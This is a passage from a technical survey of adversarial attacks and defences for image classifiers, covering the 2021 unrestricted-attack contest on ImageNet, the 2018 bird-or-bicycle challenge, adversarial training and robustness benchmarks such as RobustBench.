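$$m_{t+1} = \mu \, m_t + \frac{W * \nabla_x L\big(T(x_t), y\big)}{\|W * \nabla_x L\big(T(x_t), y\big)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(m_{t+1})\big).$$

The function $T$ randomly resizes and pads the image in 70% of the steps. $W$ is a 5 by 5 grid of weights that smooths the gradient, which has much the same effect as averaging it over slightly shifted copies of the image. The term $m$ carries over 80% of the accumulated gradient from the previous step ($\mu = 0.8$).

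In their workshop paper, the winners tested how much the flexible budget itself contributes. They attacked 1,000 photographs, using three networks to build the attacks, three others to check them and an Inception-ResNet-v2 as the hidden target. At its best setting, the ordinary attack fooled the target with 63.9% of images and had an average reward of 0.115, where the reward for each image is 1 divided by its budget. The flexible version fooled it with 69.4% and had an average reward of 0.136. Those rewards correspond to fixed budgets of about 8.7 and 7.4, so the flexible version succeeded more often with smaller changes. At the same average reward, it succeeded up to 16 percentage points more often than the ordinary attack.

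For both versions, the researchers picked the stopping probability that gave the best score on the target. An attacker could do this only with feedback from the target, and the contest leaderboard supplied a little. The choice of networks for the two groups also mattered. A longer paper, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, recommends a split in which images built on the first group seldom fool the second, because passing the check is then stronger evidence that an image will fool the target. The flexible budget improved the total score by 28% to 34% with each of the three splits tested.

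### The runner-up's frequency method

GoodAdv did not limit the change to each pixel. The team relied on the fact that people notice changes in fine detail less than changes in broad areas of light and dark. A Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ rewrites an image as a sum of waves, with low frequencies for the broad areas and high frequencies for edges and fine texture. The attack multiplies the strength of each wave by a weight, converts the result back into an image, and adjusts the weights $W$ to increase the classifier's loss $J$:

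$$W^* = \arg\max_W \; J\Big(f\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(W \odot \mathcal{F}(x))\big),\, y\Big).$$

The weights for high frequencies change faster than those for low ones, so the attack mostly alters fine detail. Red, green and blue share one set of weights, because separate sets would produce visible colour shifts. The attack multiplies each frequency in the picture by a weight, so it can strengthen or weaken frequencies that are already present but cannot add new ones.

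Two members of the team, Xiang and Chang Liu, developed a related attack after the contest. It separates an image into frequency bands, compresses the high ones into a code with an autoencoder, and searches for a code that fools the classifier. They still had to limit how much the code could change, because a large enough change produced unnatural images.

### Why small changes won

The other entries in the top five all limited the change to each pixel, directly or indirectly. Advers allowed changes of up to 32 in 255 and averaged the gradient over nine randomly altered copies of the image. The fifth-placed team allowed up to 16 and added random rotations of up to 30 degrees to the usual resizing. DemiguiseWoo's attack penalised increases in LPIPS and the squared pixel difference. It also took 45 steps of 0.36 and five of 0.072, so no pixel value could move by more than about 16.6 in 255.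 According to Zhang's *CVPR2021 Competition Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, the sixth-placed team also used a transfer attack, with 40 small steps.

The contest was meant to explore attacks without a perturbation budget, but most of the leading entries were transfer attacks with one, and the winner's main contribution was a better way to choose the budget. Chen and colleagues describe earlier attacks that change colour and texture or add motion blur as examples of what they were looking for, but no team in the top five used anything like them. The top five also didn't include any attack that generated a new picture or searched for existing photographs that classifiers get wrong.

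The scoring explains much of this. LPIPS penalised distance from the original, and the human judges gave their highest rating to images that were practically the same as the original. Advers reports that it tried many methods in the first stage and settled on small pixel changes because they got a higher machine score. In Gilmer and colleagues' classification, the contest tested an attacker who must preserve a given image and is marked down for every visible change, whereas nobody scores the pirate's cropped boxing match or the advertiser's noisy picture on how close it is to the original.

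Scoring was probably only part of the reason, because earlier colour and texture attacks also transferred badly. In the winners' longer paper, one recolouring attack fooled the surrogates 89.7% of the time but the hidden Inception-ResNet-v2 only 9.1% of the time. The corresponding figures for an attack on texture and colour were 54.2% and 12.4%. Researchers had spent several years finding ways to make small pixel changes transfer, but had worked much less on making other kinds of change transfer.

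Liu, Zhang and Zhang then applied the same methods to the texture attack. An encoder converts the photograph into feature channels, the attack multiplies or divides each channel's mean and spread by up to 3.5, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. This mostly keeps the shapes but alters colours and surfaces. With momentum, random resizing and a flexible limit on the multipliers, the attack's success rate on the hidden network rose to 58.3%. They tested the images on ten other networks, four of which appear below.

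| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under the small-change attack | Under the colour and texture attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 80.3% | 78.7% | 47.8% |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 67.6% | 65.1% | 37.4% |
| Swin-L, ordinary training | 99.1% | 66.6% | 61.8% |
| EfficientNet-L2, ordinary training | 99.5% | 81.3% | 86.0% |

On five of the six adversarially trained networks, the small-change attack reduced accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, while the colour and texture attack reduced it by 30 to 42. Some of the restyled pictures may be hard for people to recognise too, but EfficientNet-L2 still recognised 86% of them, which suggests that most stayed readable. EfficientNet-L2 was also one of the three targets in stage 2, and the small-change attack reduced its accuracy more than the colour and texture attack did. If the organisers had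 chosen adversarially trained targets, a different kind of attack might well have won, even under the same scoring.

### The promised benchmark

Chen and colleagues end by promising to turn the entries into a benchmark for measuring how well models withstand unrestricted attacks. The contest's other track, in which entrants had the weights of defended models and tried to find their worst-case accuracy, did lead to a benchmark. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (2021) describes its public site, where anyone can upload attacks and defences.

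Later work by the organisers doesn't appear to include a counterpart for unrestricted attacks. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared 55 models in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. The researchers included several organisers and both GoodAdv members who had built the autoencoder attack. They tested the models with white-box and transfer attacks and on ten sets of natural or artificially altered images. One set, ImageNet-V, goes beyond small changes. It contains 10,000 images of 3D objects from viewpoints selected by an attack algorithm to mislead classifiers. But it is a fixed collection and didn't come from the contest.

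*EasyRobust*, a toolkit that Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built at Alibaba and two universities, is even further from the contest's aim. Its only adversarial test is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that make small changes to an image, with a budget of 4/255. Its developers mention adding a collection of transferred images and another of adversarial patches, but not the attacks from 2021. The closest thing to the promised benchmark is the winners' comparison of ten networks, which they proposed as a way to test classifiers against unrestricted transfer attacks.

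## The 2018 bird-or-bicycle challenge to build a classifier that makes no confident mistakes

In 2018, Brown and colleagues at Google Brain and OpenAI designed a contest in which defenders submit a classifier that decides whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. An attacker wins by finding any picture that people clearly recognise as one and the classifier confidently labels as the other. The 2021 ImageNet competition, by contrast, had no defenders, and its scoring favoured images close to the originals.

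In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, which announced the contest, Brown and Olsson (2018) suggest that attackers could photograph birds, render them with 3D software, combine pictures in an editor or use an image generator. A warm-up with fixed attacks ended with a perfect score, but the contest itself apparently never opened.

### Choosing two classes and agreeing on labels

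The organisers wanted a task on which people can label any picture reliably and ordinary machine learning makes no mistakes on normal test pictures. The task also had to be too hard for a hand-written program. Otherwise they would have had to require entries to use machine learning, and they expected the best entries to be borderline cases under any definition of machine learning they chose.

At least three people judge each attack picture. They say whether it contains a bird or a depiction of one, and whether it contains a bicycle or a depiction of one. An answer of "definitely yes" also means the judge expects no other judge to say no. The picture counts only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object must also be either real or a photorealistic rendering, and it must be complete, unobstructed and fill at least half the picture.

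These conditions stop an attacker from winning with a picture whose label is disputable, such as a bird riding a bicycle. They also allow fewer pictures than "any picture" suggests. The judges would reject a bicycle with a sticker over one wheel, for example, although about a third of the evasive advertisements that Yuan and colleagues collected had something covering part of the picture.

### When the classifier may refuse to answer

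The classifier can answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". With $\mathcal{O}$ again the set of pictures that people can label clearly, $o(x)$ their label and $f(x)$ the classifier's answer, its confident mistakes are

$$A_c = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : f(x) \neq o(x) \text{ and } f(x) \neq \text{abstain}\}.$$

The goal is a classifier that makes no confident mistakes. Brown and colleagues argue that a system can ask for help when its confidence is low. For example, a home assistant that is unsure who should receive a private message can ask before sending it.

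A classifier that always abstained would make no confident mistakes, but it would be useless. The rules therefore require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures. If the set had 1,000 pictures, a classifier with 800 correct answers and 200 abstentions would qualify. One that answered all 1,000 and got ten wrong would be more accurate, but it would have made ten confident mistakes. The rules set no minimum coverage for the attackers' pictures, so a classifier may abstain on all of them.

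The set is private so that a team can't memorise it and abstain on everything else. A team that made many submissions might still work out which pictures were in the set, so the organisers reserved the right to run further tests. The rules allow a classifier to abstain because a picture looks manipulated.

The simplest way for a classifier to abstain is to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold, but an attacker can push the wrong class above that threshold. In the linear example from the first section, changes of 8 in 255 lowered the probability of the right class from 92% to 10%, which with two classes leaves 90% for the wrong one. With a threshold of 91%, the classifier would answer on the original picture and abstain on the altered one. If the attacker raised the budget to 9 in 255, the wrong class would reach 94% and the classifier would give the wrong answer.

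### Full access, staked prizes and a 90-day wait

Attackers receive the classifier's weights and the code for training and running it, so a defence gains nothing from secrecy. The code has to be readable, and the classifier has to process at least one picture a minute on a P100, a graphics processor of the time. Without a minimum speed, a defence could survive by being too slow to attack. Even at that speed, the 11,550 queries that Ilyas and colleagues' attack typically needed would take eight days on one processor.

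A single confident mistake would break a defence. Every Friday night the organisers would publish that week's attack pictures and send them to the judges. Defenders could appeal if they found a picture ambiguous. A new defence would have to withstand all earlier attack pictures before it could enter, which would stop teams from resubmitting a broken model unchanged.

Half of the prize pool goes to the first defence that survives for 90 days, and the other half goes to attackers. Otherwise, a defence might survive because nobody had tried to break it. The 90 days begin when a defence is "staked", meaning that there is a small prize for breaking it. A review board stakes the most promising entries. A team can also put up the money for its own defence, and gets the money back if nobody breaks it. The proposal leaves the size of the pool open.

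### Three fixed attacks and the scoreboard

For the warm-up, the organisers used three attack programs in place of human attackers. The first tries a grid of rotations and shifts and keeps the combination that raises the loss most. The second, SPSA, has a perturbation budget of 16/255 and estimates a gradient from the classifier's scores for randomly altered copies, much as Ilyas and colleagues' attack does. The third, the boundary attack, uses only the final label. It starts from a picture the classifier gets wrong and moves it towards the original, following the edge between the two classes.

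The warm-up used 1,000 attacked pictures for each of the first two attacks and 100 for the boundary attack, and it also tested common corruptions such as fog and blur. A copy of the project's page in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* gives these results for the leading entries and Google's baselines.

| Entry | Clean | Corruptions | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary |
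|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet (September 2018) | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on bird and bicycle pictures (October 2018) | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ImageNet training helped a lot with rotations and corruptions, but neither ordinary ResNet could withstand the two attacks that change pixel values. A second scoreboard, for two classes of handwritten digits, lists only Google's baselines. One of these, which Google trained adversarially with the method of Mądry and colleagues, scored 19.6% under SPSA and 0% under the other two attacks.

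TRADESv2 came within a few points of a perfect score four months after the warm-up began. Its designers, Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li, used a training method that balances accuracy on ordinary pictures against robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes applying a version of the method to a ResNet-50 for this task. It shows that when a boundary attack changed pictures of bicycles until they were close to the edge between the classes, the altered pictures had obvious features of a bird. If an attacker has to draw part of a bird to fool the classifier, the contest's judges may reject the picture as ambiguous.

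### What 80% coverage meant for attacked pictures

According to the scoreboard, every percentage is the classifier's accuracy at 80% coverage. For attacked pictures, the organisers could have calculated this in at least two ways. They could drop the 20% of attacked pictures on which the classifier was least confident and score the rest, or they could score only the attacked pictures that meet the confidence threshold that gives 80% coverage on clean pictures.

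Suppose a classifier would mislabel 30 of 100 attacked pictures. Its 25 least confident answers are all mistakes, and they fall below the threshold set using the clean pictures. With the first method, the organisers drop the 20 least confident answers, which leaves ten mistakes among 80 pictures and a score of 87.5%. With the second, the classifier abstains on all 25 and makes five confident mistakes, so it scores 95% if abstentions count as safe. The second method is closer to the contest's rules.

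The organisers probably did not use the first method. With 100 boundary pictures, it would leave 80, and no whole number of correct answers out of 80 rounds to either of the published scores, 4.0% and 8.0%. Both scores are possible out of 100. The organisers may have used the threshold from the clean pictures and counted abstentions as safe, or they may have scored every attacked picture without allowing abstention. A perfect score may therefore include pictures that the classifier would have mislabelled but was allowed to skip.

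### Training for local linearity

Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind submitted the entry with the perfect score. It uses a training method that Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) developed in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* as a faster alternative to adversarial training. Adversarial training is slow because the program must attack the model at every training step. The paper's ImageNet baselines used 30 gradient steps per attack.

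Training with fewer attack steps can fail completely. Qin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Networks trained with one or two steps labelled about 84% of clean photographs correctly but none under a strong attack. Training with four steps raised accuracy under attack to 46%, and 16 steps did almost no better.

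The weak attacks had made the loss around each photograph jagged. The gradient at the starting point was then a poor guide to the worst nearby images, so a short attack missed them, but they still existed and a stronger attack could find them. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. To measure it, Qin and colleagues compare the real loss after a change with the loss that the gradient predicts:

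$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) \big|.$$

The measure $\gamma$ is the largest error in using the gradient to predict a photograph's loss after any change within the budget. For example, if the loss is 0.1 and the gradient predicts that a change will raise it by 0.2, but the change actually raises it to 1.5, the error is 1.2. The measure was around 10 for the networks trained with one or two attack steps, and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more.

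The actual change in the loss is the predicted change plus the prediction error, so

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |\delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x).$$

If both terms on the right are small for every change within the budget, no such change can raise the loss much. Training therefore minimises

$$L(x) + \lambda \, \gamma(\epsilon, x) + \mu \, |\delta_*^\top \nabla_x L(x)|,$$

where $\delta_*$ is the change with the largest prediction error, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights.

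A linear classifier's score is predictable, but it can still fall steeply in the direction of an attack, which is why the classifier in the first section was so easy to fool. The last term of the training objective therefore penalises a steep slope. Qin and colleagues show that, under some approximations, a small $\gamma$ already forces the slope to be small for photographs that the network classifies with reasonable confidence. Including both terms still worked better on ImageNet.

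Finding $\delta_*$ also takes gradient steps, but two were enough for a budget of 4/255. Training a large ImageNet network took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processor cores. Its robust accuracy at that budget was 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and it was also more accurate on clean photographs. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) later used a similar penalty to prevent the collapse that can occur when training with single-step attacks.

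The method did badly at larger budgets. At 16/255, its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 6.1%, and its accuracy on clean photographs fell to 51.2%. The two other defences tested did little better under attack, at 6.3% and 7.5%. Yet the warm-up entry scored 100% against SPSA with the same budget. Telling a bird from a bicycle is much easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, and SPSA has to estimate the gradient, whereas the ImageNet attack used the actual gradient.

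*Unrestricted Adversarial Challenge*, the short note that accompanies Qin and Uesato's code, says they started with an ImageNet network trained for local linearity, then trained it adversarially on the challenge's pictures. It doesn't say how much each stage contributed, so the perfect score is weak evidence that training for local linearity helped.

### Why a perfect warm-up score falls short of the goal

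Brown and colleagues expected teams to find solutions that worked only on the fixed attacks, and wrote one in a few lines of code. Their defense adds random noise to each picture, then outputs 1 for the winning class and 0 for the other. The noise keeps moving the boundary between the classes, so the boundary attack can't follow it. SPSA compares the scores for two slightly different copies of a picture, and when both are 1, the estimated gradient is zero. The defense stopped both pixel attacks completely. The underlying network was no more robust than before, and an attacker with its weights could compute the gradient of the scores before the rounding.

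A good warm-up score is also limited statistical evidence. If a classifier mislabels a share $p$ of attacked pictures, the chance that it makes no mistake on $n$ random ones is $(1-p)^n$. For $n = 1{,}000$, this is below 5% when $p$ exceeds about 0.3%, so a perfect score on 1,000 pictures shows with 95% confidence that the error rate under that attack is at most about 0.3%. For the 100 boundary pictures, the limit is about 3%.

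The contest would have allowed each team ten attack pictures a day, or 900 in 90 days. If the classifier had an error rate of 0.3% on random pictures of this kind, a team that submitted 900 of them would have a 93% chance of breaking the defence. To have a 95% chance of surviving all 900, the classifier could make no more than about one error in 17,500 pictures. Even that would not be enough, because attackers could test millions of pictures on their own copy of the classifier and submit only one that it got wrong.

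The 0.3% limit applies only to random pictures from the same attack program, not to pictures that an attacker finds by a different method. A mistake too rare to turn up in a random sample can still be easy to find with the gradient.

Brown and colleagues illustrate how little a small-budget test covers by estimating the share of all possible images that lie within 16/255 of an ImageNet test photograph. They put it at no more than one in $10^{4494}$, though their formula gives about one in $10^{47354}$. Both figures exaggerate how little the test covers, because nearly all possible images are meaningless noise that the judges would reject.

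### Combining the warm-up's own attacks

A year after the perfect score, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Composite Adversarial Attacks* that both leading entries failed when an attacker combined methods from the warm-up. These methods were 17 corruptions, each at its lowest strength, the rotations and shifts, and SPSA. Both entries had scored close to 100% against each of them separately. A genetic algorithm searched for the most damaging sequence, with each attack starting from the picture the previous one produced.

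On the 250 test pictures, the combined attack reduced the accuracy of Qin and Uesato's entry to 7.9% and that of TRADESv2 to 4.0%. One of the strongest sequences adds fog twice and then SPSA's noise. Even if the fog doesn't change the label, it can move the picture closer to the boundary between the classes, so a smaller change is enough to push it across.

Mao and colleagues conclude that the two defences had severely overfitted to the individual attacks. Their result is strong evidence that a perfect warm-up score does not carry over even to slightly different attacks. It doesn't show how the entries would have done in the contest, because they counted every wrong label as a successful attack and didn't let the classifiers abstain. If it had to answer on 80% of the attacked pictures, Qin and Uesato's entry could have scored at most about 10%. But the contest's rules would have allowed it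 to abstain on all of the roughly 230 pictures it got wrong. A single confident answer on one of those pictures would have broken it, if the judges agreed on the label. Mao and colleagues include examples that they describe as unambiguous, but they do not report a test with human judges.

### What became of the contest

The organisers had promised to open the contest once somebody had conclusively beaten the warm-up attacks. In April 2020 they wrote on the project's page that they were checking Qin and Uesato's claim to have done so and "preparing to launch the full-fledged version". The note was still there when Ecosyste.ms copied the page in October 2024. According to a December 2025 listing of Brown and colleagues' repository, the project's files last changed on 17 September 2020. The repository now belongs to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

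The scoreboard has no results from human attackers, and the page has no announcement of staked defences or prizes, so the contest appears never to have opened. The organisers don't explain why on the page. Mao and colleagues' results came out three months after the last change, so they can't be why the work stopped.

### An easier task with a stricter standard

The contest's task is easier than a real service's in several ways. A labelling service has to handle thousands of overlapping labels, and its customers' pictures often show several things or only part of an object. The contest's classifier has only two classes and may abstain on a fifth of ordinary pictures. A filter that abstained at that rate on a million uploads would send 200,000 of them to human reviewers. Letting a classifier abstain without penalty also makes sense only for some threats. The team with the wrapped Yaris wanted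 the camera to report nothing, so their attack would have succeeded if the camera had abstained.

However, the standard for winning is much stricter than a service needs. A filter that stopped 99.9% of attacks would be very useful, but it would probably lose the contest in the first week. A service can also keep its weights secret, limit queries and close suspicious accounts, none of which the contest allows.

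Requiring no mistakes at all makes the contest simple to judge. A few people look at one picture and decide what it shows. Nobody has to measure its distance from an original image or decide which attacks are typical.

However, the result is a poor measure of how good a defence is. A broken classifier might have one rare flaw or fail on most attacks, and a classifier that survived for 90 days might still have mistakes that nobody found for the money on offer. The time each defence lasted would have been a rough measure of progress, but it would also have depended on the size of the prizes and the number of skilled attackers.

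## Training classifiers to resist attacks they have not seen

Both leading entries in the bird-or-bicycle warm-up relied on adversarial training, which generates attacks on the model during training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. This is the most effective known method for making a classifier withstand small changes. However, the classifier's designers have to choose which attacks to train on, and a real attacker can use a different one.

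### Finding the worst change and training on it

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the defender chooses the weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. The training program can't solve the inner problem exactly, so it runs a short attack on each batch of images, often ten steps of projected gradient descent, and then adjusts the weights using the attacked images.

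A classifier with two inputs can illustrate one round of training. Suppose the inputs are the brightness of two pixels relative to the average, 0.5 and 0.1, and their weights are 2 and 5. The score is 1.5, which gives the right class a probability of 82%. The attacker may change each value by up to 0.2. Both weights are positive, so the worst change lowers both values, to 0.3 and −0.1. The score falls to 0.1 and the probability to 52%. The program then adds to each weight a multiple of its attacked pixel value. With a multiple of 0.475, the first weight rises to 2.14 and the second falls to 4.95, whereas training on the original image would have raised both.

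Over many rounds the second weight would shrink towards zero, because the attacker can always reverse the sign of that pixel. The classifier then loses a clue that was useful on ordinary images, which is one reason robust models make more mistakes on them.

The repeated attacks also make training slow. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step.

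### Robust accuracy on the standard tests

RobustBench ranks defences by the lowest robust accuracy known for each, which is the result under AutoAttack unless somebody has found a stronger attack. The table gives RobustBench's results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The ImageNet figures come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which checked four robust models on 1,000 photographs.

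| Test and model | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, method of Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best model (2024) | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, best model (2023) | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, best of four models (Swin-L) | 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

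The best CIFAR-10 score had already reached 66% by late 2020, so most of the progress came early. Training for local linearity, the method behind the winning warm-up entry, scores 52.8%. ImageNet looks easier than CIFAR-100 only because its perturbation budget is half as large.

Some entries' AutoAttack scores overstated their robustness. One model scored 75.3% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, reduced this to 73.1%. Another fell from 71.3% to 64.2%. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers tested it on 49 earlier defences and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one. For eight of them the difference was more than 30 percentage points.

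Papers on robust models seldom report what the same network would have scored without adversarial training. Bunzel (2026) collected these figures in *VanillaBench* for the 186 models on RobustBench. The 30 ImageNet models averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered photographs, 8.5 points below ordinary networks of the same design. The true gap is probably larger, because Bunzel used older versions of the ordinary networks where possible, even though better training recipes exist.

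The break-even rule in the first section shows when the 8.5-point loss in accuracy on ordinary images is worth accepting. The ImageNet models had an average robust accuracy of 46.7%, while ordinary networks score about zero. If all errors were equally harmful, attacks would have to make up more than 15% of inputs before the robust model made fewer errors overall. If attacks were as rare as the evasive advertisements on Tieba and Weibo, one image in 930, missing one would have to do about 170 times as much harm as an ordinary error for the robust model to break even. These thresholds apply only if attackers stay within 4/255, which the advertisers did not.

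### What more data and larger models add

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so defenders now add millions of pictures from image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much this helps. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, then fitted a formula to the results. For perfect pictures it is

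$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains however large they become.

The formula showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters beat that model, which had 267 million, by about one percentage point. A much larger training run then produced the current record of 73.7%.

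However, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. This is roughly a billion times what their best model needed, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors they considered. The exact figures are unreliable because they extend a curve far beyond the data behind it and assume today's training methods and network designs.

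To explain the limit, three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the best model. They judged 727 of these invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the model did. The budget of 8/255 is therefore too large for some of these tiny images.

If people correctly labeled every image the model got right, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The match may be partly luck, because the people saw images made to fool one network, and a different network would have produced a different set. Invalid images explain little of the present gap. Removing them raises the best model's score only from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the other 1,902 errors are on images that people can still label.

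There is little sign of a later breakthrough on CIFAR-10. All 98 models that Bunzel counted in the main CIFAR-10 ranking in 2026 date from 2024 or earlier, although researchers may have stopped submitting. On ImageNet, the two largest of the four models that Reznik and colleagues checked scored 60% and 62%. The smallest scored 42%, but it also had an older design and a shorter training schedule.

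### Attacks from outside the training budget

The main test of whether this robustness carries over is *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a paper with two quite different versions. For the 2019 version, Kang, Sun and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes, each against one or two kinds of attack, and tested them against others. A score of 100 means a network resists an attack as well as a standard network trained on that attack. The unseen attacks included adversarial fog, snow and warping.

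| Training budget (L-infinity) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L-infinity attacks | Average score against six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on small changes helped against unseen attacks, but when Kang and colleagues raised the budget from 4/255 to 16/255, the networks became better at resisting the attack they had trained on and worse at resisting the others. Training with the L2 norm protected better against unseen attacks, with a best average of 50.7. The network with that average was still only about half as robust to each new attack as a network trained on that attack.

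In the later version, from 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each attack is a function $A(x, \delta)$ that alters the image $x$ according to a list of settings $\delta$. The kaleidoscope attack, for example, covers the image with coloured shapes, and its settings control the colours. Other attacks add snowflakes, wood grain or pixelation. The attacker uses the model's gradient to find the most damaging settings, so the budget $\epsilon$ limits the settings rather than the change to each pixel.

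Eight of the attacks form a benchmark. Its metric, unforeseen adversarial accuracy, is the model's average accuracy over them:

$$\text{UA2} = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{A} \text{Acc}(A, \epsilon_A, f).$$

Defenders are not allowed to train on any of the eight attacks, and they must let the attacker compute gradients. The main results use attacks of medium strength, and human judges checked that the pictures keep their meaning at that strength.

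| Model | Unaltered images | Small changes (4/255) | UA2 | JPEG attack | Kaleidoscope attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training (4/255) | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 2.5% |
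| ViT-base, L-infinity training (4/255) | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 16.1% |
| DINOv2, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% |

(A second table in the paper gives DINOv2 27.7% on small changes and 27.2% on UA2, so its small-change score is uncertain.)

The two adversarially trained models with good scores on small changes, ConvNeXt-base and ViT-base, score less than half as high on UA2. They do best against attacks that resemble the ones they trained on. Both do fairly well against the JPEG attack, which adds noise to the compressed form of the picture. They do worse against coloured shapes than DINOv2, which learned from a huge collection of unlabelled images and never trained on an attack.

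Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L-infinity training. For their two ResNet-50 models, though, the L2 model's whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L2 model averages 10.2% accuracy and the L-infinity model 10.4%.

An average also overstates how well a model resists an attacker who can choose between attacks. UA2 treats the eight attacks as equally likely, but an attacker will pick whichever works. DINOv2's accuracy is 14.2% under adversarial snow, its worst attack, and ConvNeXt-base's is 2.5% under the kaleidoscope attack. An attacker who tried all eight on every picture would reduce accuracy further.

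Training on small changes can even make a classifier worse at handling ordinary disturbances. *RobustBench* gives an example for users in which four CIFAR-10 models classify images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, and the three robust ones between 22% and 39%. *RobustBench* also reports that adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of disturbance.

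### Pictures made to split two robust models

Adversarial training might still teach a model to divide the world into classes roughly as people do, even if the model makes mistakes under attack. Reznik and colleagues tested this with pictures generated from scratch rather than altered from existing ones. They chose two of their four robust models and two classes, such as lion and race car. A search program then adjusted the inputs to an image generator until one model confidently gave the first class and the other model the second. The program needed only the models' probabilities, not their gradients. The researchers made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people which of the two classes each one showed.

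The people mostly agreed with one another. The majority view of the others predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, whereas each of the four models predicted it 49% to 51% of the time. The models' average had to be 50% however good the models were, because each picture was made so that two models would disagree about it, and exactly one of the two would agree with any given person. The result mainly shows that no model was clearly better than the other three.

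A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Some of this gap may come from the choice of pictures, because a search for images that robust models classify differently will favour ones that confuse such models in general. However, an unrestricted attacker looks for the same kind of pictures.

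### Training on perceptual distance and on several attacks

One response is to widen the budget so that it covers more of the changes that leave a picture readable. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi replaced the norm in the inner problem with a perceptual distance:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}:\ \|\phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(f(\tilde{x}),\, y\big).$$

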